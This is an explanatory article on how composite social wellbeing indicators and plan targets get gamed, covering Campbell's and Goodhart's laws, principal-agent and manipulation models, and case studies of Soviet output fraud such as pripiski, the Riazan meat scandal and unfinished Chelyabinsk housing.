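# Gaming of composite social wellbeing indicators, and what it shows about targets built from many measures

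## What is a composite wellbeing indicator, and what counts as gaming one?

A composite wellbeing indicator is a single number that represents how well the people of a town, region or country are living. Statisticians make one by putting several measurements on a common scale and combining them. The best-known example is the Human Development Index (HDI), which runs from 0 to 1 and which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) builds from life expectancy, schooling and income per person. Until 2020 the worldwide figure was rising by roughly 0.005 a year; in 2025, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), it rose by only 0.001. These figures show that progress has slowed, but not whether the slowdown is in health, schooling or income.

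Composite wellbeing indicators address an old complaint about national income. The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026) traces it to 1934, when Simon Kuznets, the economist who had prepared the first official estimates of US national income, told Congress that such estimates were a poor guide to the nation's welfare. Governments still watch gross domestic product (GDP) more closely than any other figure, but many now also publish a broader measure.

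Each separate measurement is an indicator, a number that people take as a sign of something they cannot measure directly, as a test score is a sign of learning. A government can also publish its indicators side by side without combining them, which makes a dashboard. Britain's Office for National Statistics has a large one. Its *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) draws on 59 measures that the agency publishes every year and seven headline measures that it publishes every quarter.

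To combine the indicators for a hypothetical town, a statistician picks the lowest and highest plausible values for each one, then calculates how far along that range the town falls: (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest). This step, called normalising, converts years, percentages and dollars into numbers between 0 and 1. The statistician then multiplies each number by a weight and adds the products to get a weighted average.

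| Indicator | Town's value | Range | Normalised | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life expectancy | 80 years | 65 to 85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Young people finishing secondary school | 70% | 50% to 100% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.100 |
| Median household income | $38,000 | $20,000 to $50,000 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.150 |

The town scores 0.625. Together, the ranges and weights set the rate at which one measure can be traded for another. One more year of life expectancy, a five-percentage-point increase in the share of young people finishing school, and another $3,000 of income each add 0.025 to the score.

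Suppose the mayor's re-election depends on the score. The mayor could spend a decade adding three years to life expectancy, or the town could make its school-leaving exam easier, so that 85% of young people finish school instead of 70%. Either change would raise the score by 0.075, to 0.70, but the easier exam would do so without anyone learning more.

The score becomes a target once the mayor's job depends on it. A target is an indicator or composite to which somebody has attached rewards, penalties or reputation. The stakes are how much the mayor and the town stand to gain or lose by the score. Gaming means raising a score in ways that do not raise, or that lower, what it is meant to measure.

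### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

The standard warning about targets in social policy comes from the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell, in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; reprinted as Campbell, 2011). The more a society relies on a quantitative social indicator for its decisions, Campbell wrote, the more the indicator comes under "corruption pressures", and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". People now call this Campbell's law, but Campbell spoke of two laws. The distinction is useful because an indicator can become unreliable while the work it measures carries on as before, or the work can get worse too.

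Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that the police solve, illustrate both. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could fail to record a complaint, or could record it only after solving the crime. Either would make the rate misleading, and would be hard to detect because there was no independent record of complaints. Campbell took a worse case from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, in which the pressure to raise the rate also distorted sentencing. The police could help a burglar caught in the act get a lighter sentence if he confessed to other, unsolved burglaries, because every confession improved the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that many of these burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed.

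Campbell's example from schools is an experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test. They argued that the agreement defined the goal as a higher score on that one test, which they had delivered. Most people thought this scandalous, though the contractors' reading of the agreement is hard to fault. Campbell thought that achievement tests can be good indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose their value once the scores become the aim.

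A comparison from Chicago isolates the role of stakes better than either of these. Officials there took elaborate precautions against fraud in voting but few in the census. Yet people distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census, and Campbell thought they were right. Jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, whereas until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

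Campbell described this evidence as mostly anecdotal, and it is, since it consists of cases that went wrong, with no count of those that did not. The same paper also includes a case that fits the law poorly. Campbell listed the US cost-of-living index among the indicators already used to make decisions, and later named it as one that seemed fairly immune to distortion. Using an indicator in decisions therefore raises the pressure on it but does not determine whether it will be distorted, and Campbell wanted researchers to find out what protected the indicators that were not.

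Goodhart's law, which many writers treat as the same idea, began in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks set targets for measures of the money supply that had moved steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, which the oil shock and the property boom could partly explain. But Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures central banks had chosen as targets (*Goodhart’s law*, 2018). At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (printed in *Problems of Monetary Management*, 1984). Goodhart meant the remark as a joke and claimed only limited observation for it.

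Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives a more everyday example, in which sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later. A government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings. Couples then marry without rings or have children without marrying, so ring sales no longer predict births. Nobody has cheated, and the count of rings is still accurate.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which becomes less informative about a particular student the more universities expect every student to get one. Goodhart counts her sentence as a restatement of his law, which seems generous, because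 his claim concerns a relationship between two quantities and hers concerns whether a single number still distinguishes what it used to. Her version also omits his qualification that a regularity only tends to collapse.

The meaning of Goodhart's law has continued to broaden. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, note how widely people interpret it and separate several failures that go by that name. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, defines it as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, which neither Goodhart nor Strathern wrote. Campbell's version is the most useful for wellbeing scores with rewards attached, because it is about people who have something to gain.

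### Five ways to game a score

Those people have a limited repertoire. Nearly everything they do falls under one of five names:

- False reporting: people hand in untrue figures. A police station leaves complaints off the books until it has solved them.
- Effort diversion: people move effort from what nobody measures to what somebody does. Staff at an employment office, judged on the number of cases they handle, rush their interviews and find few people work.
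- Selecting who is counted: people choose which cases enter the figure. A remedial programme admits only the pupils who did worst on a first test, some of whom had a bad day and would do better on the second test anyway.
- Crowding at a threshold: a pass mark pulls effort towards cases just short of it, and results pile up just beyond it. A school drills the pupils who are two marks below a pass and leaves the weakest alone.
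- Changing the measure itself: people get the definition, the formula or the test altered in their favour. The mayor's town makes its leaving exam easier.

Real cases often mix these. The Texarkana contractors diverted effort, from the subject to the test paper, so thoroughly that it looks like fraud.

Honest measurement error is not gaming. The census in Campbell's Chicago missed many young Black men, which biased the figures in one direction. But nobody had distorted them for gain, and there is no reason for such an error to grow as the stakes rise. It is also not gaming if the mayor lays new sewers purely to raise the life-expectancy figure, because people do live longer, whatever the mayor's motives.

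Effort diversion is hard to classify as gaming or not, because the measured part may really have improved while something else got worse. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, an article on England's National Health Service, explains that any system of targets assumes that the measured part can stand for the whole and that the omissions do not matter. If that assumption is wrong, an accurate score can go up while people end up worse off. Some cases stay in dispute even when everyone agrees on the facts. In Campbell's day, educators were still arguing over whether a teacher should be allowed to drill pupils on similar questions from other tests.

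### Ridgway's three kinds of measurement

Campbell wrote that he and many other commentators assumed that using several indicators, all admittedly imperfect, would ease the problem, but that V. F. Ridgway doubted it. Ridgway had published those doubts twenty years earlier in "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements" (*Administrative Science Quarterly*, 1956), which compares organisations that judge people by one measure, by several, and by several combined into one.

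Ridgway's conclusion about single measures was that they do motivate people, often in a useless or harmful direction. The accounting professor James R. Martin lists the cases in a summary, *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*. Investigators at a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, so towards the end of the month they picked quick, easy cases and let urgent, difficult ones wait. Production managers chasing monthly output records neglected repairs and maintenance. (Soviet factories supplied a whole literature of such stories.)

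Using multiple measures was already the fashionable answer in 1956. The management writer Peter Drucker had proposed eight areas in which a firm should measure itself, from market standing to public responsibility. Ridgway objected that a list of measures leaves each person to guess at the trade-offs. A manager who raises productivity has to judge whether the gain outweighs any harm to, say, worker attitudes. A manager under pressure to improve one measure can also find relief by easing off on another.

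A composite partly prevents this, because its weights are explicit and a manager who lets one component slide to lift another sees the loss in the same total. Ridgway granted this advantage but still concluded, with thin support from two examples, that composites can harm an organisation. In the first, the American Institute of Management scored and ranked the managements of corporations. Ridgway reported no trouble, but the Institute was an outside body, so little may have depended on its ranking. In the second, the US Air Force used a composite, and the results included tension, low morale, hostility between crews and distorted communication. These are real harms, but they are not evidence that crews raised their scores without doing better work, so Ridgway left open whether a composite with high stakes is harder to game than a single number.

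Ridgway also cast doubt on the idea that a dashboard is safe because it has no rewards attached. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, another summary of his article, the article's most-quoted point is that people tend to read measures as definitions of what matters in the job, even when managers introduce them only for information.

### What would count as evidence

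A rising score alone cannot show whether anyone has gamed it, because gaming and real improvement both raise it. Telling them apart requires a second, independent measure of the same thing, with no stakes attached. Suppose a state ties teachers' pay to its reading test. Over the next three years, scores on that test rise by 12 points, while scores on a separate reading test with no stakes rise by 4 points on the same scale. The other 8 points are score inflation, the part of a rise that does not appear on the independent measure.

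Scores from before the pay rule are equally important. If the two tests' scores moved together until the rule began, the rule probably caused them to diverge. If they were already diverging, the tests may never have measured quite the same skill. Goodhart's observation about the money supply was somewhat similar, because the measures that central banks had not chosen provided a rough comparison for those they had.

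Different kinds of gaming need different checks. Auditors can catch false reporting by going back over the records, but they will find nothing wrong where people have diverted effort and reported the results truthfully. In Vietnam, the US military replaced wildly inflated estimates of enemy casualties with a count of bodies on the battlefield, which was conservative and could be verified. According to Campbell, having bodies to count then became a goal in itself, which a recount would not have revealed. Finding diverted effort requires looking at what the target leaves out. In the English health service, a target for quicker access to family doctors led some practices to stop taking advance bookings. A survey of patients revealed the scale of the problem: 30% said their practice did not let them book three or more working days ahead. Without a matching survey from before the target, we can't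 tell from this figure how much of the problem the target caused.

It also matters who runs the check, because, as Goodhart noted, authorities that set a target often want to claim success and may hold back when they notice manipulation. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered what the contractors were teaching. Testing whether composites are harder to game requires two targets with similar stakes, one narrow and one broad, and an independent check on each. If combining indicators makes gaming harder, the gap between the score and the check should be smaller for the broad target.

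## When should adding indicators reduce gaming, according to theory?

The simplest argument for adding indicators is that each one then counts for less, so there is less to gain from gaming it. In the hypothetical town, making the leaving exam easier added 0.075 to the score because school completion carried a quarter of the weight. With a fortieth of the weight, the same change would have added 0.0075, and the mayor might not have thought it worth the trouble. This argument fails quite easily, and a small model shows when it holds.

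### Ten indicators instead of one

Suppose people facing a score can do two things about each indicator i. Real effort, eᵢ, improves the thing that the indicator stands for. Gaming, gᵢ, improves only the number. The score is

S = Σ wᵢ(eᵢ + gᵢ),

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Each point of score earns a reward b, so b stands for the stakes. Gaming also has a cost, in staff time, risk of exposure or bad conscience. Let that cost be cᵢgᵢ²/2, so that the first tricks come cheap and each further one costs more than the last.

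One more unit of gaming on indicator i earns b·wᵢ and costs cᵢ·gᵢ. People carry on until the two are equal, which happens at

gᵢ = b·wᵢ/cᵢ.

Each unit of gaming adds wᵢ to the score, so total score inflation is

b·Σ wᵢ²/cᵢ.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) give a more general version of this formula in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. The weight is squared because giving an indicator more weight both attracts more gaming and makes each unit of gaming move the score further.

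With b = 1 and equal weights, the formula works out as follows. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter.

| Target | Working | Score inflation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One indicator, c = 1 | 1² ÷ 1 | 1.00 |
| Ten indicators, all with c = 1 | 10 × 0.1² | 0.10 |
| Ten indicators, nine with c = 1 and one with c = 0.01 | 9 × 0.1² + 0.1² ÷ 0.01 | 1.09 |
| Nine indicators, all with c = 1 | 9 × (1/9)² | 0.11 |

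Going from one indicator to ten cuts inflation by 90%, provided all ten are equally hard to game. If one of them costs a hundredth as much to game as the others, inflation is 1.09, slightly worse than with a single indicator, and about 92% of it comes from the cheap one. A government that started with nine solid indicators and added this one for completeness would have raised inflation almost tenfold. (A real indicator has a ceiling, since no more than 100% of pupils can finish school, so the damage would stop somewhere.)

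Even when all ten indicators are equally hard to game, using ten instead of one probably reduces real effort as much as gaming, because both have costs of the same shape. If effort eᵢ on an indicator costs eᵢ²/2, people choose eᵢ = b·wᵢ, and their effort adds 1.00 to the score with one indicator but only 0.10 with ten. Gaming accounts for half of the rise in the score in both cases. To bring real improvement back to 1.00, the government has to raise b from 1 to 10, which also brings inflation from gaming back to 1.00.

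The mix improves if real effort raises many indicators at once and gaming does not. Adding indicators is not enough by itself. Suppose a state ties teachers' pay to ten reading tests instead of one. A child who learns to read better does better on all ten, so a teacher who puts in effort e, at a cost of e²/2, earns the full reward however many tests there are. Real effort still adds 1.00. Drilling for the format of one test helps only on that test, so inflation is 0.10, and ten-elevenths of the rise is genuine.

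By the same reasoning, adding indicators does not reduce the gain from a trick that raises all of them. Suppose a school can raise its averages by keeping weak readers at home during test week. This raises all ten results for the same effort as raising one, and it adds 1.00 to the score whether there are one, ten or a hundred tests. For anyone designing a composite, the number of indicators a single trick can raise is therefore more useful to know than the total number of indicators.

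Squared costs also favor composites because they give people a reason to spread their gaming across indicators. Suppose instead that an agency has a fixed budget for gaming, and that each unit of gaming on a given indicator costs the same as the one before. The agency then does best by spending the whole budget on the indicator with the highest weight per unit of cost. If all ten indicators have a unit cost of 1, a budget of 1 inflates the composite by 0.10. If the unit cost of one indicator falls to a tenth, the agency can game that indicator by ten units and inflate the composite by 1.00, as much as it could inflate a single-indicator target at full cost. Under squared costs, the same reduction raises inflation only from 0.10 to 0.19.

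The more realistic assumption depends on the method of gaming. Entering a false number takes about the same effort whether the lie is large or small, at least until somebody checks, but drilling pupils takes more hours for each extra mark than for the last.

Giving the soft indicator little weight or dropping it brings inflation back to 0.11. But somebody presumably added it because it stood for something people care about, and dropping it leaves that unmeasured.

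### What the score leaves out

When American school reformers proposed paying teachers by their pupils' test results, opponents replied that teachers would give up work on pupils' curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing to teach the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employer hires someone who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

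Suppose a teacher's employer can measure students' basic skills but not their reasoning. An extra hour teaching basic skills leaves the teacher with less time and energy, so an hour teaching reasoning becomes harder. A higher reward for basic skills therefore takes effort away from reasoning (effort diversion), even though the reward for reasoning is still zero.

Leaving measurement error aside, the best reward for a unit of basic skills in this model is

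B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the employer of a unit of basic skills, B₂ is the value of a unit of reasoning, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much reasoning each extra unit of basic skills displaces. If both are worth 1 and each unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of reasoning, the best reward is 0.5, half of what basic skills are worth. If reasoning is worth 2, the best reward is zero. If reasoning is worth more than 2, the formula turns negative, which would mean paying teachers for lower scores. Teachers can produce low scores with no effort, so the employer does best to offer no reward, even if the test is perfectly accurate.

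Whether the effect is positive or negative depends on how the tasks interact. If teaching basic skills makes reasoning easier to teach, the best reward for basic skills goes up. The opponents' argument holds only if the two compete for the same hours.

It also needs teachers to do some good work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people on a fixed wage will work up to some limit because they enjoy the work up to that point, and their starkest result depends on this assumption. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder takes care, and without care the job is worthless. For a flat fee, the builder will work a certain number of hours and does not mind how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for care. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would make the builder spend all those hours on finishing on time,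 so the best linear contract has no bonus.

The all-or-nothing part of this result looks like a product of the assumptions, since a builder with some pride in the work would not respond so strongly to a small bonus. The general lesson is more robust. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it, and when the employer cannot measure the task, only the second option remains. This helps explain why so many employers with good measures of output still pay flat wages, which had puzzled economists.

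An employer can sometimes split a job, giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with stronger rewards, and another person the rest, with weaker ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that this is the best division in their model even if the two workers are identical. They also concede that some tasks can't be separated, since a factory worker can always work faster by taking less care.

Gaming is another reason to keep rewards weak, because it uses up resources and produces nothing. In the example of the ten reading tests, suppose society values each point of real improvement at 1 and loses the resources used for both effort and gaming. The best reward is then b = 1 ÷ (1 + Σ wᵢ²/cᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight on test i and cᵢ is how hard that test is to game. The best reward is 0.50 with one test and 0.91 with ten that are each just as hard to game, so adding tests can justify a stronger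 reward. If one of the ten is 100 times easier to game, the best reward falls to 0.48.

Adding the missing measure is the obvious remedy, and it works under an exact condition. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, studies the sets of financial and non-financial measures that firms call balanced scorecards. Budde defines a set as balanced if no change in behaviour can move one measure without also moving another measure or the employer's goal. In a balanced set, some weighted sum of the measures matches the goal, and rewarding that sum brings out the best possible effort, at least from an employee who does not mind risk.

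For example, a test score may rise with both learning and drilling. The score alone fails the condition because drilling raises it without increasing learning. If the school also records the amount of drilling, subtracting the effect of drilling from the score leaves learning, so the pair is balanced. The extra measure, which must have a negative weight, helps because it records the gaming, but most composites have no such component.

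Budde also shows that adding measures only partly solves the problem if the employer cannot write one of the necessary measures into a contract, perhaps because it comes from a customer survey that would not stand up in court. Public composites face a more basic difficulty. In the model of ten indicators, each indicator has its own form of gaming, which moves only that indicator. A new indicator can draw effort to a neglected task and still introduce a new form of gaming, so no list of such indicators is balanced, however long.

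Sometimes a measure rewards effort in the wrong situations. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a model by the economist George Baker in which people work hard when effort moves the measure, which is not always when effort is valuable. The employer's best response is to offer weaker rewards than earlier theory recommended.

Baker later proposed a way to gauge the mismatch, which Budde extends to several measures. The method represents the goal and the measure as arrows, whose coordinates show how much they respond to each task, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. In Budde's model, the square of that cosine is the share of the attainable gain that an employer can get by rewarding the measure. Suppose a clinic's goal depends equally on treating patients promptly and on listening to them, so its arrow is (1, 1). Rewarding a measure that responds only to promptness, (1, 0), can achieve half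 of the possible gain. The number of patients seen per hour goes up with promptness and down with listening. If its arrow is (1, −0.5), rewarding it achieves only a tenth of the possible gain. If its arrow is (1, −1), it is at right angles to the goal's arrow, and the employer does best not to reward the measure at all.

Averaging indicators does not help if their arrows all point the same way. Ten measures of promptness, each with the arrow (1, 0), average to (1, 0). Adding indicators brings a composite closer to its goal only if the new ones respond to things the old ones missed.

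### People who differ in their talent for gaming

If everybody faced the same costs of gaming, score inflation would do little harm to a ranking, since everybody's score would rise by the same amount. Hennessy and Goodhart work this out for a statistician who fits a prediction formula to clean data and publishes it, after which people manipulate the data that go into it. If the statistician knows what manipulation costs, subtracting a constant from every prediction restores the original accuracy. (If the cost depends on the percentage by which people alter a figure, the statistician has to shrink the coefficients instead.)

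People still manipulate, because anyone who stopped would get a prediction that is too low. Their effort is wasted, but the predictions are accurate, so a statistician who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prevent the manipulation.

Two common techniques do reduce the waste, though statisticians adopted them for other reasons. Ridge regression limits the sum of the squared coefficients to stop a formula from fitting accidents in the data. The same sum drives inflation in the formula at the start of this section. The other technique, averaging the predictions of several models, is another case of dilution, so it helps only if the models differ. Hennessy and Goodhart find that averaging two models that would each provoke the same amount of manipulation cuts what people spend on it by up to half. The reduction reaches half only when the models have no inputs in common, and there is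 none when they are identical.

Subtracting a constant no longer corrects for gaming once people differ in how well they can game. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, distinguish a person's "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were watching, from their gaming ability. An observer sees only the combined result. A high mark in an admissions test might come from good preparation or from an expensive tutor in test technique. As the stakes rise, the marks reveal more about gaming ability and less about preparation. Showing the marks to more observers can also make them less informative for those who already had them. For example, a country ranking could become less useful to aid donors because investors have started to read it too.

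Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give an example of an official deciding how much weight to put on such a score when natural actions and gaming ability vary equally and independently. The official starts with data from before anyone had a reason to game, which justify a weight of 1, meaning that the score is taken at face value. People respond by gaming. The official collects new data and lowers the weight, and people game less. If the official keeps adjusting, the process can settle at a weight of about 0.68, which is also the weight justified by the data collected under it.

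The best weight is lower still, about 0.59. At 0.68 the weight already fits the data as well as it can, so a small reduction does almost no harm to the fit, while it does reduce gaming and so makes the data better. Their formula for the average squared error puts numbers on this:

| Weight on the score | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (ignore the score) | 1.00 |
| 1 (face value) | 1.00 |
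| 0.68 (adjust until it settles) | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (best) | 0.29 |

Taking the score at face value is no better here than ignoring it and treating everyone as average, even if the official corrects for the average amount of gaming. Nearly all of the improvement comes from adjusting the score's weight to fit the gamed data, and lowering it further from 0.68 to 0.59 adds little. The lower weight is also hard to maintain, because people game less at 0.59 and the official has to resist raising the weight to the 0.74 that the new data would justify. The advice also assumes that gaming ability is worthless. A college that thinks a talent for cramming will help students later may have good reason to rely on the score more.

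*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the analysis from this single measure to scores with many components, such as credit scores. A borrower can spread the same spending over several cards, which lowers the share of each card's limit in use without making default less likely. As in the model of ten indicators, people distort each component in proportion to its weight and to how easily they can distort it. Raising the stakes makes decisions less accurate, however many components there are.

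The best score in Ball's model uses different weights from those that would look right in the data. If two components are equally informative when nobody games them, but people differ more in their ability to game the second, the data would justify shifting some weight towards the first. The best score shifts more. Reducing both weights would achieve nothing, because a bank that understood the score would just react more strongly to each point. So the score has to overweight some components to make up for underweighting others.

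Hiding the components gives composites an advantage over dashboards, separate from dilution. A bank that sees every component will choose the weights that fit best after the gaming has happened, and borrowers, knowing this, game accordingly. A bank that sees only the total cannot reweight the components, and Ball proves that its decisions are then more accurate, except in the special case where gaming makes all the components less informative to the same degree. With only one component there is no advantage, since the total reveals it. The argument requires that users never see the components, so it supports few of the composites that governments use, because most public indices are published with all their components.

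In Ball's model, people who are good at gaming one component can also be good at gaming the others, which seems realistic. For a score with ten equally weighted and otherwise identical components, Ball's formula implies that gaming adds about three times as much random error when the same people are best at gaming all ten as when skill at gaming one is unrelated to skill at gaming the others.

All of these results are for weighted sums, and multiplying the components or taking their minimum changes the incentives. The results also assume that the score's designer knows roughly how hard each component is to game, or how much people differ in their ability to game it. Designers of public indices rarely know either in advance.

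### Four predictions

The theory leads to four predictions about real composites:

1. Adding indicators reduces score inflation when all of them are about equally hard to game. Since real effort may thin out as well, the share of a rise that an independent check confirms is a better test than the amount of inflation.
2. When the costs of gaming differ, most of the gaming goes to the indicator that is cheapest for its weight. One component should improve much faster than the rest, and it will often be one that the people facing the score report themselves.
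3. Whatever the score leaves out suffers, if it competes for the same time and money as what the score includes. The damage should grow with the stakes. Adding a measure of the neglected thing should bring effort back to it, along with attempts to game the new measure.
4. Indicators that share a weakness do not protect each other. If one office supplies all ten figures, or if leaving out the same few people improves all ten, the composite should be about as easy to game as a single number.

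## Did Soviet planners stop gaming by adding plan indicators?

Soviet planners ran an economy on targets for some sixty years. When managers found a way to game one indicator, planners tended to add another or replace it, but this mostly did not stop the gaming. The record is not a clean test of composites, because nobody compared a narrow target with a broad one that had the same stakes, but it does show in detail what managers did as planners added and removed indicators.

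### How a director earned a bonus

The Politburo set priorities, the state planning committee (Gosplan) turned them into production quotas, and the ministries divided the quotas among factories and farms. Most industrial quotas were in roubles at fixed prices, while those for food and timber were in weight or volume. A director's income and career depended on the ratio of output to quota. According to Joseph Berliner's 1957 study of Soviet managers, cited in Harrison's *Forging Success* (2010), a director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the quota lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, and up to 200% in individual cases. Other managers at the factory shared in the gains, so they had good reason to help.

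Few directors wanted to exceed 100% of their plan by much, because a good year encouraged planners to raise the next quota. Harrison found 16 false reports that state the percentage claimed. The lowest was exactly 100% and the median was 100.9%, so even made-up results clustered at or just above 100%.

Bonuses of this size probably encourage fraud in any economy. Harrison cites a 2009 survey of firms in more than 50 countries. Accounting fraud that year had affected 6.6% of firms that gave senior executives no performance pay, and 15.5% of firms where performance pay made up more than half of their pay. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with Campbell's law.

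### Tonnes, roubles and the giant nail

Western economists, including Nove (1958) in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*, called these quotas "success indicators". The choice of unit affected what factories made. Nove gives examples, which he describes as semi-anecdotal, in *An Economic History of the USSR 1917-1991*. Steel mills with quotas in tonnes made their sheet too heavy, because orders for thin sheet put the quota at risk. Hauliers with quotas in tonne-kilometres (one tonne carried one kilometre) sent lorries on useless journeys. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained about heavy chandeliers, which factories made to fill quotas in tonnes, and about oversized sofas, which were the easiest way to fill a quota in roubles.

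In the best-known story, a nail factory made thousands of tiny nails when its quota was set by number, and one enormous nail when it was set by weight. The enormous nail comes from a joke in *Krokodil*, a Soviet satirical magazine, around 1960. The editors must have expected readers to recognise the problem, but the joke is not evidence of what any factory did. Nove's examples of steel and sofas are better evidence, though they don't show how much of Soviet output was affected.

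None of this required a false report, since the steel weighed what the mill said it did. Quotas for the gross value of output allowed something closer to fraud, because the total included unfinished goods. F. I. Kushnirsky, who spent almost 14 years at a Gosplan research institute in Ukraine before emigrating, explains in *Soviet Planning* that a factory could meet its plan by finishing few products and letting half-made ones pile up. Managers also understated the stock of unfinished goods when they drew up the plan and overstated it when they reported the results.

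### Goods that did not exist

Managers who still fell short could add fictitious output to their reports. Everybody in the economy knew the Russian word for these additions, *pripiski*. In a secret decree in July 1946, the government called them a criminal practice and condemned the courts for leniency. Courts held 160 trials between that October and the following June. In the first four months, prosecutors charged 249 people and convicted 242. Most offenders went to prison, and four were sentenced to death.

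The campaign soon faded. The Communist Party's control commission normally dealt with fraud by party members, and Harrison found 88 cases between 1943 and 1962 in which it upheld the complaint. The average loss in these cases was more than ten times as large as in the trials. Yet four in five ended in a transfer to another post or something milder, and Harrison detected no relation between the penalty and the size of the fraud. More reliable punishment would have made gaming riskier, but capable managers were scarce, and their superiors often needed the false figures too.

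On 31 August 1943, for example, a tank factory in Chelyabinsk told Moscow that it had met its August plan, which it actually completed on 15 September. That left it far behind for September, with 44% of the month's tanks still to build on the last day. The provincial party secretary knew about the shortfall, but instead of exposing it, he told the director to make it up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3% of its September plan, and four days later the minister congratulated the director on third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew they hadn't earned the prize and began to grumble, which is probably how the story came out.

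Buyers had to collude as well, since they would notice if goods did not arrive. In November 1960 the government of Ukraine let farms meet their potato quotas with certificates promising to ship potatoes in the spring. Officials in the Ovruch district issued certificates for 2,000 tonnes, and the state procurement office paid the farms 340 roubles a tonne. By spring the promised potatoes were gone, so the farms bought them back, on paper, at the retail price of 700 roubles a tonne. The farms had now met their delivery plan, and the procurement office had met its own because its books showed 2,000 tonnes bought and sold at the proper margin. The farms lost 720,000 roubles, and people in eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes.

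Theory predicts that several indicators give little protection if one trick raises them all, and here one fictitious sale met the targets of two organisations. The buyer's separate accounts could not serve as a check on the seller because they were part of the fraud. Only figures that neither side's plan depended on, such as the farms' losses or the amount of food in the shops, could have provided a check.

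### Meat and housing

Khrushchev wanted Soviet citizens to eat as much meat per head as Americans by 1965. The target was meant to improve welfare, but the plan measured meat deliveries to the state, which had to rise from 8 million tonnes a year to more than 20 million. The province of Riazan was to lead this effort. Its party secretary, Aleksei Larionov, made extravagant promises, Khrushchev endorsed them in public, and other provinces copied them.

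Reported deliveries soared at first. According to Harrison, who draws on work by the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses. Officials counted some meat more than once as it circulated between provinces, and counted future deliveries as if they had already taken place. One province could fill its quota by buying meat from its neighbours, but this stopped working when all of them tried it. By October 1960 Riazan's collective farms had 2.6 million roubles in the bank and debts of 350 million. Many farms could not pay their workers, who stopped turning up. The scandal became public in January 1961. Larionov shot himself, and the affair still counted against Khrushchev when his colleagues removed him in 1964.

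Housing plans were also gamed, on a smaller scale. In 1957 the government promised to end the urban housing shortage within 10 to 12 years. In the last days of 1960, the leaders of Chelyabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they had no floors, plaster, running water, drains or heating, and some had no roofs. The city had done much the same in the two previous years, and in 1959 its executive shared a bonus of a million roubles for completing a plan that it had illegally cut and then failed to complete properly. The residents provided the independent check in this case, by complaining until the press took it up.

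Harrison makes a good case that gaming limited the damage in Riazan, although the usual view is that gaming ruins an otherwise sensible target. The meat target was impossible, and meeting more of it honestly would have meant slaughtering more of the breeding stock, leaving people with even less meat later. If that is right, a tamper-proof count of deliveries would have made things worse, because deliveries in a single year were a bad measure of how well people would eat.

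### How much of the record was false?

Émigrés who had worked in Soviet factories and statistical offices mostly said that small falsifications were routine, while large ones were dangerous and therefore rare. Large frauds were more likely to reach a court or a commission in Moscow, which would explain why the average fraud in the archives was so large, at 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party's investigations. Harrison thinks that small frauds outnumbered the reported cases by a hundred to one or more. His estimate rests on an analogy with surveys in which 2% of scientists admit to fabricating data and 34% admit to lesser malpractice, so it is little more than an informed guess.

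In 1956 Nove made a reassuring argument that became known as the law of equal cheating. If managers exaggerate output by the same proportion every year, the reported growth rate is still correct even though the level is too high. A factory that makes 100 tonnes one year and 110 the next, and overstates both figures by 5%, still reports growth of 10%. Gregory Grossman, another economist, complained that the law owed its "unmerited throne" to convenience. He and other critics expected managers to cheat more when plans were more ambitious.

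The party's files support the critics. Fraud cases peaked during the war, again in 1952 and most sharply in 1960. The average case was larger in years with more cases, which suggests that the peaks reflect more fraud rather than more enforcement, since a crackdown should bring in smaller cases. The control commission also apologised in 1961 for paying too little attention to the warnings. Harrison concludes that fraud probably did little to distort growth over decades but could have made the figures for particular years unreliable.

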